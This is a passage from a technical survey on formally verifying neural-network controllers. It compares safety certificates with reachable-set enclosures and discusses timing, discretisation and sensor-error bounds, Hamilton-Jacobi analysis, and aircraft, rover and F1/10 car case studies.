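| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
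| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Obtaining a proof for the lane-following controller came with a much lower reward, while the other tasks show only small differences. The planar quadrotor needed four controllers for the fixed obstacles and two for the moving ones. Every proof applies to a discrete-time model in which a ReLU network approximates the plant, so the proofs do not cover the error of that approximation.

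Wu and colleagues also ran each task for 500 steps from 10 million random initial states and saw no violation. By the formula for safe runs, this gives 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most about one in 2.2 million. The evidence for the steps beyond each task's proof is strong but only statistical. Wu and colleagues call their guarantee clearly weaker than invariance.

### Choosing between a certificate and an enclosure

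Whether a bounded-time proof is enough often depends on the task. An aircraft encounter or a docking manoeuvre ends, so a reachable tube that extends to the end covers the whole task. A thermostat or a balancing controller runs indefinitely, so a bounded-time proof covers only the start of its operation.

A certificate covers all time, but even when a loop is safe, training may not find a certificate or the verifier may not be able to confirm it. A failed search, like an inconclusive enclosure, therefore doesn't show whether the loop is safe. A valid certificate may also leave out safe initial states, as V does in the two-variable loop for x2 between 0.5 and 0.8. An enclosure doesn't require finding a certificate, and it follows the initial set the designer cares about. When Zhou and Tripakis tried NNV on their largest exact-move network, it analysed 50 steps in a few seconds. On some of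 the other networks, NNV and JuliaReach failed because their enclosures had grown too large.

When a loop settles, combining the two methods reduces what must be proved with each. The certificate has to hold only near the resting point, where the plant is often close to linear, and the tube has to be computed only until every trajectory has arrived there. At that moment, the tube must still be narrow enough to fit inside the invariant set. This can be difficult to achieve. In the competition, no tool could prove that the cart-pole settles from the full initial set.

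## From the verified model to the physical loop

A safety proof covers the trajectories of a mathematical model. The physical loop can differ from that model in its timing, its sensor errors, the plant's physical properties and how the plant moves between time steps. The proof applies to the physical loop only if the model accounts for these differences or if engineers can bound their effect.

### When the controller acts

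Timing alone can change whether a controller meets its requirement. The competition's single-pendulum controller does so if it holds each input for 0.05 seconds, but misses the deadline in the run that Sasaki and colleagues report for continuous feedback.

A controller with fresher information can do worse, as the scalar loop dx/dt = u with u = −x shows. From x = 1, continuous feedback brings x down to e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 after half a time unit, because the input weakens as x falls. If a sampled controller instead holds its first input, u = −1, for the whole half unit, x falls to 0.5. Only the sampled loop therefore meets a requirement that x be below 0.55 by then. The pendulum's network may weaken its input in the same way, although Sasaki and colleagues don't give a cause. The reverse can also happen, as in Jiang's thermostat, where a longer control period made the room unsafe. Neither continuous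 nor sampled feedback is always the cautious assumption, so the model needs the timing of the real controller.

Sasaki and colleagues' table and text disagree about immrax's result on the attitude control benchmark. The table lists it as "falsified". Their closing discussion supports this verdict, because it says continuous feedback visibly changes the outcome on this benchmark, and the three other tools proved the requirement. But they describe no run that enters the unsafe box, whereas they do describe a failing run for the pendulum. The benchmark's description may have added to the confusion, because it requires the state to avoid the box and then gives the aim as showing that this requirement "does not hold". A single validated run that enters the box under continuous feedback would confirm the table's verdict.

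Real clocks also fluctuate slightly, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* points out, so a physical controller has neither a perfectly fixed period nor continuous feedback. Sometimes one proof covers all the possible periods. In the scalar loop, a trajectory that starts a period at x0 follows x0 (1 − t). If x0 is between −2 and 2, the trajectory stays in that range for the next two time units. The interval [−2, 2] is therefore invariant even if the readings are irregular, as long as they are never more than two time units apart.

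### Why faster control can be harder to verify

The same study examined how the control frequency affects a proof. Its plant is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. The state is the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A network estimates both from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple rule turns the estimates into a steering angle.

No formula describes every image the camera might take, so a second network, trained to generate runway images, replaces the camera. Its inputs are p, θ and two other variables that represent variations in the surroundings. Together, the two networks form a single ReLU network that takes the state as input and that ordinary verifiers can handle. A proof then covers the images the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce others.

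The analysis divides the state space into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, it computes which cells the aircraft can be in one step later. It then works backwards from the states off the runway to find every cell that might lead there. From the remaining cells, the aircraft stays on the runway forever, according to the model:

| Control frequency | Cells shown to be safe |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
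| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

According to the study, the drop to zero comes from abstraction error, which accumulates at every step. The drop doesn't show that the aircraft becomes dangerous at 100 Hz, and control engineers usually expect better performance at higher frequencies.

A rough calculation shows that this error can be large. If the 128 columns span a runway 20 metres wide, each cell is about 16 centimetres wide. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways at 0.87 m/s, so it moves less than a centimetre in 0.01 seconds. But a set of states that filled one cell now extends slightly into the next, and the analysis has to count all of that next cell as reachable. At 100 Hz, the computed reachable set can therefore spread across 100 cells, or almost 16 metres, in a second.

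For continuous feedback, the study replaces the network around each cell with a linear function plus an error range. The closed loop then becomes a differential equation whose solutions CORA can enclose. The analysis rounds to whole cells only once per time step, however often the controller acts, which avoids most of the accumulated error.

The 84% safe share is not yet proven, because a verifier must still confirm that the error ranges hold for every state. The verifiers alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute the ranges for about 80% of the cells, even with a limit of 12 hours for alpha-beta-CROWN. Most of the other ranges were correct, and a few were too narrow by about 5%. Widening all the ranges by 10% lowered the safe share only to 83%, so the result is not very sensitive to small errors in them.

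### Motion between the steps

As the example of the two approaching aircraft showed, a violation can fall between two checks, and computing the state exactly at each check doesn't prevent this. Take

dx1/dt = x2, dx2/dt = −x1,

starting at (0, 1). The solution is x1(t) = sin t. A check every π seconds finds x1 = 0 each time, although x1 reaches 1 halfway between the first two checks. If the limit is x1 ≤ 0.5, the state is in violation for two thirds of that interval.

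A bound on how fast x1 changes makes it possible to verify safety between checks. If the checks are δ apart, every moment is within δ/2 of one, so an x1 that changes at a rate of at most L can exceed its value at the nearest check by at most Lδ/2. Here L is 1, so checks every 0.1 seconds require a margin of 0.05. Checks every π seconds would require a margin of 1.57, which is too large to be useful when the limit is 0.5.

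Euler models such as CLIPPER's introduce a second error, because the recorded states are approximate. A proof about such a model applies to the differential equation only with a bound on both errors. Akinwande and colleagues warn that performance in continuous time doesn't automatically carry over to discrete time. To run CROWN-Reach on their models, they removed the part of the tool that encloses the motion within a step.

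Akinwande and colleagues list the single pendulum's requirement as failing in the Euler model, although the control period is still 0.05 seconds. Suppose, for simplicity, that the controller accelerates the pendulum towards upright at a constant 2.2 rad/s². In the worst case, the pendulum starts 1.175 radians from upright and moves further away at 0.2 radians per second. Its angle after 0.5 seconds is then 1.175 + 0.1 − 0.275 = 1 radian, which just meets the limit. Euler's method updates the angle using the velocity at the start of each step, so every change in velocity affects the angle one step late. After ten steps (0.5 seconds), the angle is 1.0275 radians, and the requirement fails.

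The same delay can make a model too pessimistic in one step and too optimistic later. In the emergency braking problem that Akinwande and colleagues also study, the distance to a stopped obstacle falls by the current speed times 0.05 seconds at every step. The car slows down during the step, so it travels a little less than that. With constant braking at 10 m/s² from 30 m/s, the model gives a stopping distance of 45.75 metres, while the true distance is 45. But the real controller receives the true distance to the obstacle, which is slightly larger than the model's, and may brake less as a result. The car could then end up closer to the obstacle than the model predicts.

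### An error bound for Euler models

If M is the largest magnitude that the second derivative of the state can have during a step, one Euler step misses the true state by at most Mδ²/2. Later steps can magnify this error. Let Λ be a bound on how steeply the closed loop's rate of change depends on the state, including the network's response. After time T, the total error is at most

(Mδ / (2Λ)) (e^(ΛT) − 1).

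This bound is correct but often far too large. For the two-variable loop starting at (0, 1), M is about 30 and Λ is about 10.2. With δ = 0.1, the bound is roughly 4,000 after one time unit, but the actual error in x1 does not exceed 0.26 at any step. The formula applies the fastest possible growth to every error, while most errors in this loop die out.

A better approach is to account for the error at each step and let the enclosure carry it forward. CLIPPER's models already add a disturbance ε to the rate of change. If ε can take any value of magnitude up to Mδ/2, the model's possible next states include the true one. In the two-variable loop, the allowance is 0.15 per step for δ = 0.1 and 0.0015 for δ = 0.01, though the smaller step size requires ten times as many steps.

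A proof with this allowance covers the true states at the end of every step. Adding the margin for motion between the checks extends the proof to all times. M has to hold wherever the true trajectories can go during a step, and a tool can establish this by the guess-and-check method of Taylor models. The published CLIPPER tests don't include such an allowance. For the simple car, ε represents only the benchmark's own disturbance, and in nearly all the other problems it is zero.

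### Errors in what the controller reads

So far the controller has read the true state. Suppose instead that each reading in the scalar loop may be off by an error e of magnitude up to 0.1. The controller then outputs −(x + e), and one period of length 0.5 turns x into 0.5x − 0.5e. Each error can shift the state by up to 0.05, but every period also halves the effect of earlier errors, so the combined effect of all errors never exceeds 0.1.

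A loop with a large transient can amplify errors instead. In the two-variable loop, a reading of x2 that is always 0.1 too low acts like the constant output error described earlier. This error adds (1 − e^(−t))² to x1, an amount that reaches 0.25 at t = 0.69 and approaches 1 over time. If x2 starts at 0.75, x1 peaks at 1.875 with correct readings. With the error, it peaks at 2.16, which exceeds the limit of 2.

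Errors that change sign at random would largely cancel out, so random simulations seldom show the full effect. An attacker who controls the sensor can keep the error on the harmful side throughout the transient, and an ordinary fault can do the same, such as a camera network that misjudges the distance in the same way while the sun is low. An enclosure covers all these cases if, at each reading, the tool widens the set of states by the error bound before passing it to the network. The tool then computes the plant's motion from the original set, using the wider range of inputs.

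*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) computes the worst possible errors with a different method. The method starts from a function l(x) that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at failure states, typically the signed distance to the failure set. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value of l that the worst errors can cause between time t and the horizon T if the loop is in state x at time t. It serves the same purpose as the worst margin of a trajectory in signal temporal logic, but it covers every permitted sequence of errors.

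At the horizon, V(x, T) = l(x). For a short time step h, the earlier values follow approximately from the later ones:

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and min over e of V(x + h f(x, N(x + e)), t + h).

The loop can fail now, or the error can push it towards a state from which it fails later. As h shrinks to zero, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation,

min { ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with H = min over e of ∇V · f(x, N(x + e)).

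H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves under the most harmful error. If V(x, 0) is positive, no permitted errors can make a loop that starts at x fail before T. The method can also include disturbances to the plant by minimising over them.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis traditionally also searches for the best control input, assuming that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by analysing a given controller, so they search only over errors and disturbances. For a simple controller, they can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, a verifier bounds the outputs over all possible readings, and the method assumes the worst control input within those bounds. This can make V too low but not too high, so a positive value still proves safety.

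### From taxiing to a rover in the dark

In Lin and colleagues' first case study, an aircraft again taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. A network estimates its position and heading from images, and a formula with two gains computes the turn rate. They measured the network's errors on test images from the flight simulator X-Plane, then computed V over a 20-second horizon for error bounds that cover different shares of these errors. Each computation took at most two seconds.

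The proof shows that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays safe up to a coverage of 0.9968, meaning with error bounds wide enough for 99.68% of the observed errors. This figure applies to individual images, so it is not the probability of a safe run. If the errors in successive images were independent, they would stay within the bounds throughout only about 53% of 200-image runs. The other runs might still be safe, because one larger error need not push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof doesn't apply to them.

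At a coverage of 0.997, the original controller can fail, but Lin and colleagues found other gains that remain safe. One unsafe controller reacts so strongly to its estimated position that an error in that estimate sends the aircraft off the runway. Another relies too much on its estimated heading and lets the aircraft drift away while it appears aligned.

Their second study concerns a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s between obstacles. With its headlights off, the error bound grows by 0.1 metres per second for each position coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second for the heading. After five seconds in the dark, the rover may misjudge each coordinate by up to half a metre. Switching on the lights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

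Lin and colleagues analysed a model predictive controller stored as a table and a neural network trained to imitate it. More starting states count as potentially unsafe for the network, partly because it imitates the table imperfectly and partly because the verifier's bounds are loose. For the stored controller, they ran 10,000 simulations from every grid point, with random errors. These missed many unsafe states that the value function identified. The simulated estimates stabilised after a tenth of the runs, so one could easily have mistaken them for the true worst case.

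The analysis also determines when the rover should switch on its lights. Lin and colleagues first find the states from which the rover would fail even with perfect estimates. For every other state, they compute how long it can drive in the dark before estimation errors could take it into that set. The rover switches on its lights when this time runs out, which happens slightly earlier with the neural controller.

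In a simpler test with one obstacle, NNV's estimate of the unsafe starting region was 1.9 times as large as theirs at a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 seconds. NNV replaced the set with a box at every time step, and the extra space in each box enlarged the estimate, an effect called wrapping. A tighter setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but was intractable for longer horizons.

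The grid limits the Hamilton-Jacobi method to plants with few state variables. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million points, while the competition's 12-variable quadrotor would need more than 10^24. The solver approximates V on the grid, so a strict proof also needs a bound on that error. Both case studies used computer models, and the rover's error rates are assumptions.

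### Tests on a racing car

The F1/10 is a small autonomous racing car that navigates with LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser beams to measure distances in many directions. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov and colleagues set out to verify a neural controller for the car and to compare the model with the real car. They needed a bicycle model, which combines the wheels on each axle into one, to describe how the car moves, and an observation model to compute the LiDAR readings at a given position.

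The observation model makes this task harder than most of the competition's benchmarks, where the network reads a few state variables directly. Here the controller receives many distances at once, and a small change in position can change all of them. The observation model can also be wrong in ways that the bicycle model cannot correct. For example, if a shiny surface deflects a beam, the sensor may report open space where there is a wall, and a proof that assumes ideal readings doesn't cover the resulting steering command.

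*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) returned to the F1/10 to narrow this gap. It used real data with substantial adversarial noise to train two networks: a noise model that reproduces the noise, and a denoiser that filters it before the readings reach the original controller. With the noise model, the number of crashes in simulation was very close to the number in the real experiments, and the crashes followed similar paths. This is good evidence that sensor noise explains much of the difference between the ideal model and the car.

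The study then used Verisig to verify the loop with these additions. For one controller and one noise model, Verisig proved that the car takes a right-hand turn safely if its coordinate x1 starts between −0.1 and 0.1, in the middle of the hallway. The study trained noise models of several sizes to find the largest that Verisig could handle. A more detailed noise model may match the car better, but it makes the proof harder.

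The similar crashes support the noise model only under conditions like those in the experiments. A different hallway could produce noise that the model never generates, in which case the proof would not apply.

If a verified car crashes, at least one assumption of the proof is false, unless the verifier or its implementation has an error. Engineers can look for the false assumption by comparing the recorded readings with the observation model and the recorded motion with the bicycle model. Safe runs provide weaker evidence. By the earlier formula, 20 independent safe runs show with 99% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 21%.

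Even a short drive, however, produces many readings that engineers can check against the error bounds. If a reading falls outside the bounds, they can widen them and repeat the proof without waiting for a crash. The proof also has to cover more than one turn, and for a whole lap, every possible state at the exit of one turn would have to lie within the verified starting set for the next.
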